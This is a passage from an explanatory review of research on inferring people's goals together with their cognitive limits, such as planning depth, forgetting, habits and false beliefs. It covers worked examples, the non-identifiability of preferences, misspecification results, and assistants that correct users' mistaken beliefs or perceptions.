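The other two tests used data from real people. In a colour-naming game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A shade that most people call purple may be better described as "blue" if another purple is beside it. Each search step is another round of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. With a budget of zero, the speaker describes the colour literally.

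The data covered 948 games and almost 47,000 rounds. When Jacob and colleagues estimated a separate budget distribution for each level of skill, the model identified the colour the speaker meant 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the random-error model. When they grouped rounds by difficulty instead, it scored 82.7%, slightly below the random-error model's 83.5%. The budgets were still informative, because they varied with skill and difficulty more clearly than the random-error model's β did. The least successful players looked like purely literal speakers, and the more successful ones like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only in the hardest rounds.

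In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player explores. The model assumes that players are trying to win and uses estimates of how they value positions, learned earlier from about six million moves played online. On a smaller set of games, it predicted 44.2% of moves. A model that varied how much players trust their first instinct, instead of how long they search, predicted 43.8%, and a model with no search predicted 42.1%. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game.

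The large gain in accuracy appeared only on data that the model had generated. With real people, the model predicted little or no better than its rivals, and its main advantage was that the budgets varied sensibly.

### Depth that changes with the problem

People seem to adjust their planning depth to the problem, so an assistant may not be able to rely on one typical depth for each person. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), 65 people used their phones to draw paths through all the "gems" on a grid without crossing any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems. Some problems could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required a plan that covered up to eight gems.

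The researchers compared participants' first attempts, up to the point where they backtracked, with eight simulated planners that looked from one to eight gems ahead. For each group of problems, the planner that most often fitted best looked only as far ahead as the problems required, whether the gems were worth normal or double points. No planner with a fixed depth fitted as well across all the problems, although one that always looked eight gems ahead did about as well once the researchers added random slips. Slips that ignored the value of each move also fitted better than the kind of error in the choice rule. Because the comparison pools the participants, it doesn't show that each of them adjusted their planning depth.

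In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million chess games. They measured how much a chess program's choice of move improves when it searches to a depth of 15 instead of 1. Players spent longer on positions where the deeper search helped more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. Jacob and colleagues' model allows a different budget for each decision, but it draws every budget from the same distribution, whatever the position. An assistant might do better to record how a person chooses her planning depth. It could also time her pauses, which are evidence of how long she searched.

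*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring both a goal and a changing planning depth from human behaviour. The method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A second stage finds how much weight to give each policy in each state. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

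| Model | Road crossing: actions predicted | Highway: actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Reward learned, mix of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Reward learned, depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Actions copied, no reward learned | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting planning depth vary within an episode accounts for roughly a third to a half of the improvement over assuming unlimited foresight. Near a vehicle, the fitted depth became shallower for pedestrians and deeper for drivers. Copying people's actions directly gave the best predictions but doesn't reveal what people want.

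In the road and highway tasks, ignoring people's limited foresight harmed the predictions of their actions much more than it changed the estimate of their goal. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred correlated with those from the unlimited-foresight model at about 0.75 in the road task and 0.86 in the highway task. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.88.

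The inferred depth is also an uncertain measure of the individual. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but this correlation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task scores. On the highway, drivers who reported more impulsive movement changed their depth more near other cars (a correlation of 0.42 after the same control), but estimates of how much each driver's depth changed were only weakly consistent across separate training runs.

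### Forgetting

Someone who plans well can still choose badly if she has forgotten what she saw. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu and colleagues simulate a person who reasons correctly from memories that decay. She starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and one of the two arms at the top contains the same object. The sooner she reaches the matching arm, the more she earns. She sees only the squares around her, so she has to look into the room first to learn which object to match.

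The reward-independent factor θ is a single number here, the forgetting rate. At each step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, and a default value takes its place. A sighting therefore survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is about 8% after five steps when θ = 0.4.

She then applies Bayes' rule to whatever she still remembers. Because old memories can change, she has to work out a new belief from her whole remembered history instead of updating her last one. Finally, she picks an action by the choice rule, using Q-values that depend on this belief and allow for her own forgetfulness.

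In the model, a simulated person with perfect memory glances into the room and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 she lingers to collect more sightings, and at θ = 0.7 she sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. At θ = 1 she skips the room and guesses. An assistant that infers only goals might mistake the lingering for a preference for the room.

### The nested particle filter

An assistant watching her has to infer both θ and what she remembers at the moment. An exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because the number of possible memory sequences grows with every step. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a nested particle filter. The assistant keeps a list of candidate values of θ and, for each candidate, a sample of imagined memories. Every candidate and every imagined memory has a weight. After each action, the assistant does the following:

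1. It moves each imagined memory forward one step, adding what the person has just seen and deleting sightings at random at that candidate's forgetting rate.
2. It works out what the person would believe if she had that memory.
3. It finds the probability that someone with that θ and that belief would take the action that she actually took.
4. It multiplies the weight of the imagined memory by this probability.
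5. It multiplies the weight of each candidate θ by the weighted average of the probabilities for its memories, and rescales the candidates' weights to sum to one.
6. It rescales the weights of the memories within each candidate in the same way.

Suppose there are two candidates, θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.7, with equal weight and 100 imagined memories each. The person sees the ball once and, two steps later, turns back towards the room. For simplicity, assume people turn back 5% of the time if they remember the ball and 80% of the time if they have forgotten it.

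| θ | Memories that still contain the ball | Chance of turning back | New weight of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 of 100 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 9 of 100 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The assistant now thinks she is probably a forgetful person, and it raises the probability that she has forgotten this particular ball from 0.55 to 0.95. It can use that probability to judge whether she needs help now, and its estimate of θ will still be useful in the next maze.

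Step 3 requires a policy for every candidate θ, and each policy takes a long time to compute. Zhu and colleagues therefore computed policies in advance for eleven values, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. They tested the filter on simulated people with each of these values. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps it was about 0.009. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze.

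In one example where the true θ was 0.4, the assistant was unsure for some time whether it was 0.4 or 0.6, which produce similar behaviour. The assistant also learned more slowly when the person acted very randomly. These tests favoured the method because the simulated people forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed, and their true θ was always among the values it considered.

How much a person's actions reveal about planning depth and memory also depends on the task. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated people who paid to uncover rewards in a branching tree before choosing a path. Each simulated person looked one, two or three levels ahead and remembered the last two or five rewards they had uncovered, giving six combinations. In a tree with two levels, inference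 picked the right combination 17% of the time, which is no better than chance. With five levels, it was right 88% of the time. An assistant that watches someone do an easy task may therefore learn nothing about their limits.

Researchers have also inferred forgetting rates from real people during a task. Nioche, Murena and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget*, built a vocabulary tutor and ran it with 53 people over a week. In the simpler of their two models, the probability of recalling a word after n presentations is

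exp(−f (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ t)

Here t is the time since the last presentation, f is the learner's initial forgetting rate, and d is how much each repetition slows forgetting. If f is 0.5 per day and d is 0.4, the learner recalls a word one day later with probability 0.61 after one presentation and 0.74 after two. The tutor updates its estimates of f and d by Bayes' rule after every answer and uses them to choose the next word. The other model estimates both numbers separately for every word.

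A vocabulary tutor has an advantage over the assistant in the maze because each answer shows directly whether the learner remembers the word. Most assistants would have to work out what someone has forgotten from what she does next.

### A reminder, advice or silence

Zhu and colleagues then let their assistant choose at each step whether to stay silent, remind the person of something she had seen, or tell her which way to move. Silence carried no penalty, a reminder carried a small one, and advice carried a larger one. The assistant tracked θ and the person's memories with the particle filter.

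The simulated person always believes a reminder, which restores the lost memory. She follows advice only when she is unsure what to do, measured by how evenly her policy spreads probability over the actions.

The assistant mostly stayed silent up to θ = 0.3, gave many more reminders and some advice from 0.4 to 0.8, and relied more on advice from 0.9. It tended to give reminders near the end of a trip, shortly before the person had to choose an arm. The decay formula helps to explain this timing. At θ = 0.4, a reminder survives two more steps with probability 0.36, so it is worth giving late. At θ = 0.9, that probability is only 0.01.

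Reminders and advice also fail in different circumstances. Advice affects only the next move, and in this model a person who is confident but wrong ignores it. A reminder corrects the belief behind her mistake and can influence several moves, if she trusts it and doesn't forget again. Zhu and colleagues assume that people always trust reminders, but they did not test this on anyone. Their results show which kind of help the assistant chose and when, but not how much more reward people earned than with a simpler assistant.

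### What each method takes as known

The methods differ most in whether they are given the goal. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers more unknowns than most: the rewards, the penalties for actions and the mistaken beliefs of a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. The evaluation model in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* also leaves the goal unknown, and its assistant learns while it helps.

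| Method | Goal | Limit inferred | Inferred during the task? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, maze | Inferred | Search steps | No | Simulated people |
| Jacob and colleagues, colour naming | One of three colours, recorded in the training data | Rounds of reasoning | No | Records of people |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Given | Positions explored | No | Records of people |
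| Kim and colleagues | Inferred | Steps of foresight | No | Records of people |
| Wu and colleagues | Inferred | False beliefs | No | Simulated animal |
| Zhu and colleagues, forgetting | Given | Forgetting rate | Yes | Simulated people |
| Nioche and colleagues | Given | Forgetting rate | Yes | 53 people |
| Zhu and colleagues, proposals | Inferred | Effort of evaluating | Yes | Simulated people |

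All of these methods also assume that the form of the cognitive limit is known. For example, the assistant in the T-shaped maze is given that memories decay at a constant rate and only has to infer the rate. None of the methods infers an unknown goal and a cognitive limit together while a real person works on the task.

Knowing the goal makes the inference much easier. If the person has seen the ball and then walks to the wrong arm, the assistant in the maze can attribute this to forgetting or a random slip, because it knows which arm she wants. If she might want the other arm, the same walk could also mean that she remembers the ball but doesn't care about it. Her earlier moves may help distinguish these explanations, since someone who wanted the other arm all along would have had no reason to go back to the room and check.

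## When can goals and other factors not be told apart?

An assistant may be unable to separate a person's goal from the other factors in her choices, even if it knows her policy exactly and so can predict what she will do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such an assistant, even if it also knows the task, cannot work out what she wants unless it makes assumptions that her behaviour cannot confirm.

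They describe a person as a pair, written here as (D, R). R is her reward function. D is her planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her habits, limits and false beliefs. R corresponds to ω and D to θ, except that D can be any rule, whereas θ only sets the parameters of a user model whose form the assistant already knows. A pair fits her behaviour if D(R) = π, where π is her policy.

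Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner D for which D(R) = π. This holds because D can ignore the reward function and always return π. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

### The daily café

Suppose a woman goes to the same café every day, although there is another one across the street. She may like the café and choose well, dislike it and choose what she dislikes, or be indifferent and go there out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy can be explained in each of these three ways by pairing a goal with a way of choosing.

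| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, chooses well | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her going there, and warn her when it will be closed |
| Dislikes it, chooses perversely | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Get her to the other café |
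| Indifferent, acts from habit | Ignores rewards and always does the same | 0 for everything | Nothing, since no advice can make her better or worse off |

All three pairs predict that she will be at her usual café tomorrow. The habit planner would make the same prediction with any other reward function, because it ignores rewards. She may wish every morning that she were across the street, in which case the assistant should send her there.

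A subtler form of the perverse explanation reverses both parts of any pair that fits her behaviour, including the true one. The new reward function, −R, gives everything the opposite value, and the new planner, −D, produces for each reward function the behaviour that D would produce for its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation. If she loves strong coffee but sometimes forgets the opening hours, the reversed pair describes someone who hates strong coffee but acts exactly as a forgetful lover of it would.

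This ambiguity limits what an assistant can guarantee about its regret, which is the reward the person loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose one café is worth 1 to the woman and the other is worth 0, and the assistant has to book one of them. If it books her usual café, she may lose the full 1. If it tosses a coin, she loses 0.5 on average, whichever café she prefers. No other rule guarantees a smaller average loss, even if the assistant has watched her for years.

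### Why simplicity does not help

The perverse explanation seems contrived, so one could try to exclude it by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000 bits long, and each small conversion in the argument adds at most 20 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits her behaviour produces her policy, so a pair shorter than 980 bits would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits, which is impossible. Each of the three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so none is longer than 1,020 bits. The true pair can therefore be at most 40 bits shorter than these three, and it may be much longer.

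Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an accurate account of a person's goals and mistakes is much longer than the simplest accounts that fit the same behaviour. It has to settle many details, such as why anchoring appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their own minds. Nobody has yet found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

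Even if the conjecture is false, an assistant that prefers simple explanations should consider the reversed pair about as probable as the true pair. The reversed pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex, and both predict her behaviour perfectly.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, but they would have to know it first. The argument needs only a language in which basic operations, such as picking the largest of several numbers, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the conclusion.

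### Learning the biases from examples

An assistant must therefore assume something, and the practical question is how little is enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two assumptions on the simulated grid travellers. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained it to reproduce the travellers' policies, then searched for the reward function that best explained each policy.

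The researchers assumed throughout that people with a given bias plan the same way on every map. In one version, they also gave the network 7,000 examples in which the goal was known and had it infer the goals in another 1,000. In the other version, they gave it none of the people's goals but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that people are close to optimal. They tried both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people, covering six ways of planning, each with and without random errors.

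The table shows the reward someone would get by planning perfectly for the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum and averaged over all twelve kinds.

| How the method treated the planner | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are optimal apart from random error | 79.7% |
| Learned it, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
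| Learned it, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Yet the version with no help predicted behaviour best. For the six kinds of people who made no random errors, it predicted 63% to 73% of their actions on new maps, compared with 56% to 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that an assistant has understood someone's goal.

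Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network plans only approximately. When people were optimal, an exact planning calculation obtained 98.1% of the maximum, while the two learning methods obtained 86.9% and 88.5%. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages over all twelve kinds of people are more favorable to learning, since the exact calculation averaged only 71.9% after doing very badly with some people who made random errors.

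A later paper, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), avoids the approximate planner by training a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards. The network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling how people plan. The method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person in Shah and colleagues' test. In another test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A policy trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards.

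The method also worked well on demonstrations that consistently aimed at the wrong place, as long as each goal led to a different wrong place. An assistant trained this way could understand what someone wants even if she always picks the café she likes less, provided its training examples included such people and what they really wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. But people must behave the same way in the examples as they do later.

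It is hard to get examples of real people's behaviour paired with their known goals. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulations partly for this reason. Researchers who collected such examples from volunteers would have to decide what the volunteers wanted, and if they were wrong about the volunteers' biases, they would not find out.

### Biases that reveal the goal

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make a goal easier to infer if the assistant knows the bias. They simulated people with eight types of bias in 20 small random problems and inferred their goals using Bayes' rule. For seven of the eight types, the simulated people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational people did, at least at some strength of the bias.

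In their example, a driver has to merge between two cars, and the observer wants to know which of four reward functions she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing from her driving. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges otherwise. Her driving gives the observer about one of the two bits needed to identify her reward function.

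Random errors can also reveal how much better one option is than another. If someone always picks the better of two cafés, her choices don't show how much better it is. Under the choice rule with equal defaults and β = 1, a person picks the better café 73% of the time if it is better by one unit and 95% if it is better by three, so an assistant that knows β can estimate the difference from how often the person picks the worse one.

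When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as rational apart from random error, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior beliefs. In one case, which resembles the maze with two stars, a short-sighted person settles for a small reward nearby and the observer misreads this as a preference. In many cases, however, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also gave better results than assuming random error. A rough model of the right bias may therefore be good enough, at least for simulated people with one bias each.

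### When the user model is slightly wrong

Real people have many biases at once, so every user model will be misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish misspecification from ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the behaviour even though the user model is correct. A more precise user model can remove some ambiguity, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

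In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that an assistant using the choice rule with equal defaults will still identify the best actions if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. This holds even if the person's errors don't follow the choice rule or the assistant has the wrong β. With two options, a default of strength k is therefore harmless as long as k is less than βΔu. The commuter's default of 2.2 outweighs an advantage of 1, which is why the goal-only assistant got her preference backwards. An assistant that assumes perfect rationality has no such margin for error.

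Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the user model can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. When actions can vary continuously, such as how much milk to pour, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the user model and still lead the assistant to badly wrong reward parameters. In the proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, people with one particular taste might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pour exactly the amount the assistant saw. Hong and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely in practice.

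Their second theorem is more encouraging. Write ω̂ for the inferred reward parameters, π for the person's true policy and π̂ for the user model. Under certain conditions,

𝔼‖ω̂ − ω‖² ≤ (2/c) 𝔼_s[D_KL(π(·|s; ω) ‖ π̂(·|s; ω))]

The left side is the expected squared error in the goal. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted action probabilities are from the true ones. The constant c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter keeps rising. Many plausible biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

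The bound guarantees that a better user model leads to a smaller maximum error, but that maximum can still be large. At the commuter's true preferences, the goal-only assistant predicts that the commuter takes the new road on 73% of mornings, when the actual figure is 23%. The divergence is then 0.54 and c is about 0.18 over the relevant range, so the bound allows an error of up to 2.5 units, and the actual error was 2.2. The assistant could not calculate the bound, because that requires comparing the two policies at the person's true goal, which it doesn't know.

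Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which the hidden goal was the position of the landing pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players' combined behaviour and treated it as the true policy. They then moved the user model in steps from near-perfect play towards this policy, and the error in the inferred position shrank. They could do this because they knew where the pad was in every game. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can't improve its user model in this direct way.

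Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that an almost correct discount rate for later rewards does not guarantee that the resulting best policies will be almost right. In 2022 they had supposed that it did. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where one reverses the other's ranking. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities, so an assistant that overlooks a person's slightly false belief about the roads has no guarantee either.

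The same paper also proves that almost identical policies can come from reward functions that are almost 1 apart. Under the choice rule, someone who likes one café better by 0.001 units picks it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. Confusing the two preferences hardly matters, because going to the wrong café would lose the person only 0.001 units. The distance measure ignores the size of the stakes, so the theorem is sometimes less of a problem for an assistant than it sounds.

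Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, but Skalse and Abate say this is rarely true in practice. Skalse and Abate's negative results are for the worst case among a very wide range of reward functions. They acknowledge that some of these results might not hold for a narrower range that still includes the true one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better guarantee for a narrower class of errors. It assumes that the person acts in every environment as if she were pursuing one reward function close to her true one. Acting on the inferred reward in a new environment then gives results about as good as the person's own. The guarantee covers someone who slightly misunderstands the task, or whose choices are more random than the assistant thinks. It would not cover a strong habit that she has in one town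 but not in another, because no single reward function would explain her behaviour in both. It also excludes people who never make random errors, because the method uses those errors to measure how strong their preferences are.

### Ways round the result

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. If the assistant assumes that the woman at the café is roughly rational, it can exclude both the perverse planner and the planner that ignores rewards. To exclude the pair in which she simply wants to do whatever she does, it also has to limit what the reward function can depend on, for instance to the coffee, the price and the distance. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, which had to tell a dislike of museums from a dislike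 of distance, used both kinds of assumption.

Assumptions of this kind can get around the whole theorem, but behaviour alone can't show whether they are right. If the woman has a strong habit, an assistant that assumes she is roughly rational will mistake the habit for a taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that the person's policy is fixed, and infers the goals of someone who is still learning. It may be safer to assume that a newcomer is getting better at choosing cafés than that she already chooses well. But her progress also fits the reversed pair, in which she has the opposite goals and is getting better at avoiding what she wants.

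Another way around the theorem is to look at how people decide as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps leading to it differ. Part of the theorem depends on seeing only behaviour, and that part no longer applies if the assistant has evidence about those steps. But nothing inside a brain is labelled "chance of winning", so the assistant must still know how to interpret the evidence.

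Data from several tasks can resolve the ambiguity between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one place but not in another. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues that reduces this ambiguity by combining several environments, for people whose choices are random in a particular way. If the woman moves to another town and again settles on the café with the strongest coffee, a habit of going to one address can't explain it. But the reversed pair also predicts her choice there, and in every other town. Without further assumptions, Shah and colleagues' learner obtained only 2.6% of the reward, even with thousands of maps.

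An assistant can also change the costs or the options and see how the person responds, but not every change separates goals from other factors. Suppose the café across the street cuts its prices by an amount worth c units to her. The log-odds that she goes there become β(Δu + c) − k, where Δu is the café's advantage before the cut and k is the strength of her habit. The assistant can learn β by varying c, but it still can't separate βΔu from k, because neither changes with the price.

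To separate them, it needs a change that affects the preference and leaves the habit alone, or the reverse. Doubling the stakes is one such change. If the commuter's default stays fixed, her 23% rises to 45%, so the log-odds go from −1.2 to −0.2:

βΔu − k = −1.2

2βΔu − k = −0.2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives βΔu = 1, so k = 2.2, and both values are correct. If her default adjusts to the stakes, as rational inattention predicts, the figure is 72% instead, and the same calculation gives βΔu = 2.1 and k = 3.3. The experiment therefore works only if the assistant knows how her default responds to the stakes. The assistant must also know what would double the stakes for her, which already requires some knowledge of her goal.

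An assistant that has seen only part of someone's policy can learn more of it through experiments. But the theorem still applies, because it holds even when the assistant already knows what the person would do at any price and any stakes. Experiments can therefore separate preference from habit only once the assistant has assumed something about how the two combine.

Finally, an assistant needs to know only enough about the goal to choose its advice. Skalse and Abate allow for this by making the equivalence of two reward functions depend on their intended use, and one can likewise treat user models as equivalent if they call for the same help. In the café example, the assistant can ignore the possibility that the woman is indifferent, because no advice would then be wrong. Ambiguities that don't affect the advice therefore don't matter, but the theorem about regret still applies because others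 do affect it. The woman may like the usual café, or she may prefer the other one and go to the usual one out of habit. Both explanations fit her behaviour equally well, and they call for opposite advice.

The assistant may still be able to give good advice if a mistake would do little harm. Suppose it suggests that she try the other café once. If that café is worse by one unit, she loses one unit. If it is better by one unit and she switches for the next 100 days, she gains 100. The suggestion is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that she would prefer the other café. But if she goes back to her usual café the next day out of habit, even if she preferred the other one, she gains at most one unit, and the chance has to be more than 50%.

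## Can an assistant help without ever learning the goal?

An assistant that cannot tell whether the woman likes her usual café or goes there out of habit can still help if it knows something about her that is true either way. For example, if she wrongly believes the café across the street is closed on Mondays, the assistant can correct her without knowing which coffee she prefers.

An assistant can learn a reward-independent factor, such as a false belief, on tasks whose goals it knows, and then use it on a task whose goal it doesn't know. Knowing the goals of the practice tasks removes much of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the assistant only has to infer how the person chooses. But the assistant has to assume that the factor carries over to the new task.

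### Carrying out the intended move

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this idea to people who misjudge what a machine's controls do. Suppose someone steering a small cart presses button A to move it left, but A moves it down and button B moves it left. An assistant that takes her button presses at face value will infer that she wants to go down, while one that accounts for her mistake can press B for her.

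The cart's movements show how the buttons really work, not what she expected, so the assistant has to infer her beliefs from the buttons she presses. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the real transition probabilities and P_θ(s′ | s, a) for the ones she believes in. On practice tasks, where the assistant knows the reward function R, it calculates the Q-values of someone with a given set of beliefs:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

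Here γ is the discount on later rewards. The choice rule, with equal defaults and β = 1, turns these Q-values into action probabilities. The assistant then looks for the θ that makes her recorded actions most probable.

One practice task is not enough to infer what a person believes the buttons do. If the target is always the top left corner, the assistant could explain any button press by assuming the person thinks every button leads there. Using several targets rules this out, because the same beliefs must explain the person's actions toward all of them. In simulations on a grid of 49 squares, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of practice targets rose. The beliefs were also easier to infer when the simulated person mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square than when the mix-up varied between squares.

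Once it has learned θ, the assistant no longer needs a reward function. When the person chooses action a_h, it takes the action

a* = argmin_a D_KL(P_θ(· | s, a_h) ‖ P(· | s, a))

This is the action whose real result comes closest to the result she expects. Reddy and colleagues call the method internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

Suppose she expects button A to move the cart left with probability 0.9, down with probability 0.05, and nowhere with probability 0.05. The real probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for A, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for B. The divergence is 1.80 for A and 0.04 for B, so the assistant presses B. It would press B whether she was heading for a door or a charging point.

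The method suits any goal because it makes the machine behave as the user expects. If in every state some action has exactly the result she expects, her plan works as she imagined and earns the reward she expected. If no action matches exactly, the assistant can only pick the one whose result is closest, without knowing which differences matter to her.

Learning the beliefs and the goal together is much harder. The method can in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to recover. In one of their simulations, a competing method that learned both at once did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

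### Twelve players and a lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested their assistant on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places. Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in counterbalanced order, so some people had the assistance first and others second.

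Without help, participants played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed the lander. The beliefs that best explained their actions matched a slower game than the real one. With assistance, they landed more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and players made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it steady.

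Their questionnaire answers fit the method's purpose. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Average agreement that it carried out their actions, with no mention of intention, rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The improvement does not prove that players held the belief the researchers inferred. Someone who understands gravity but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The study compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so a system that simply slowed the lander down might have done as well.

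### Correcting what the person sees

The cart's operator can keep her false belief, because the assistant works around it. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, instead changed what people saw so that their beliefs about the current situation would become accurate. They call this assistive state estimation. The assistant shows the observation

õ = argmin_o D_KL(b(s) ‖ b̂_θ(s | o))

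where b(s) is its own belief about the state and b̂_θ(s | o) is what it predicts the person will believe after seeing o. The factor θ now describes how she interprets what she sees.

Suppose a visually impaired person could be in any of 100 positions in a building, and the assistant, which knows her position, can name one object in front of her. A plant is visible from four positions and a computer from only one. Naming the plant leaves her with a one in four chance of picking the right position, so the divergence is ln 4 = 1.39. Naming the computer reduces the divergence to zero if she knows where the computer is, but otherwise she learns nothing and it stays at ln 100 = 4.61. The better clue therefore depends on what she knows, but not on where she wants to go.

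To learn θ, the assistant asks after each practice round what the person was trying to do, and works out a near-optimal policy π for that task. It then predicts her actions as

P(a | o) = Σ_s π(a | s) b̂_θ(s | o)

and looks for the θ that best explains what she did. It needs no goal when it later chooses what to show her.

Twelve people each performed four tasks. The researchers assumed they knew the distortion in the first two tasks and had the assistant learn it in the other two.

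| Task | What the assistant changed | Comparison in the statistical test | Result | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time | Which row came next | Rows in random order | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% (p < 0.01) | Mixed from round to round |
| Driving with delayed video | Old images, replaced by predictions of the current view | The delayed video | Higher scores (p < 0.001) | Counterbalanced |
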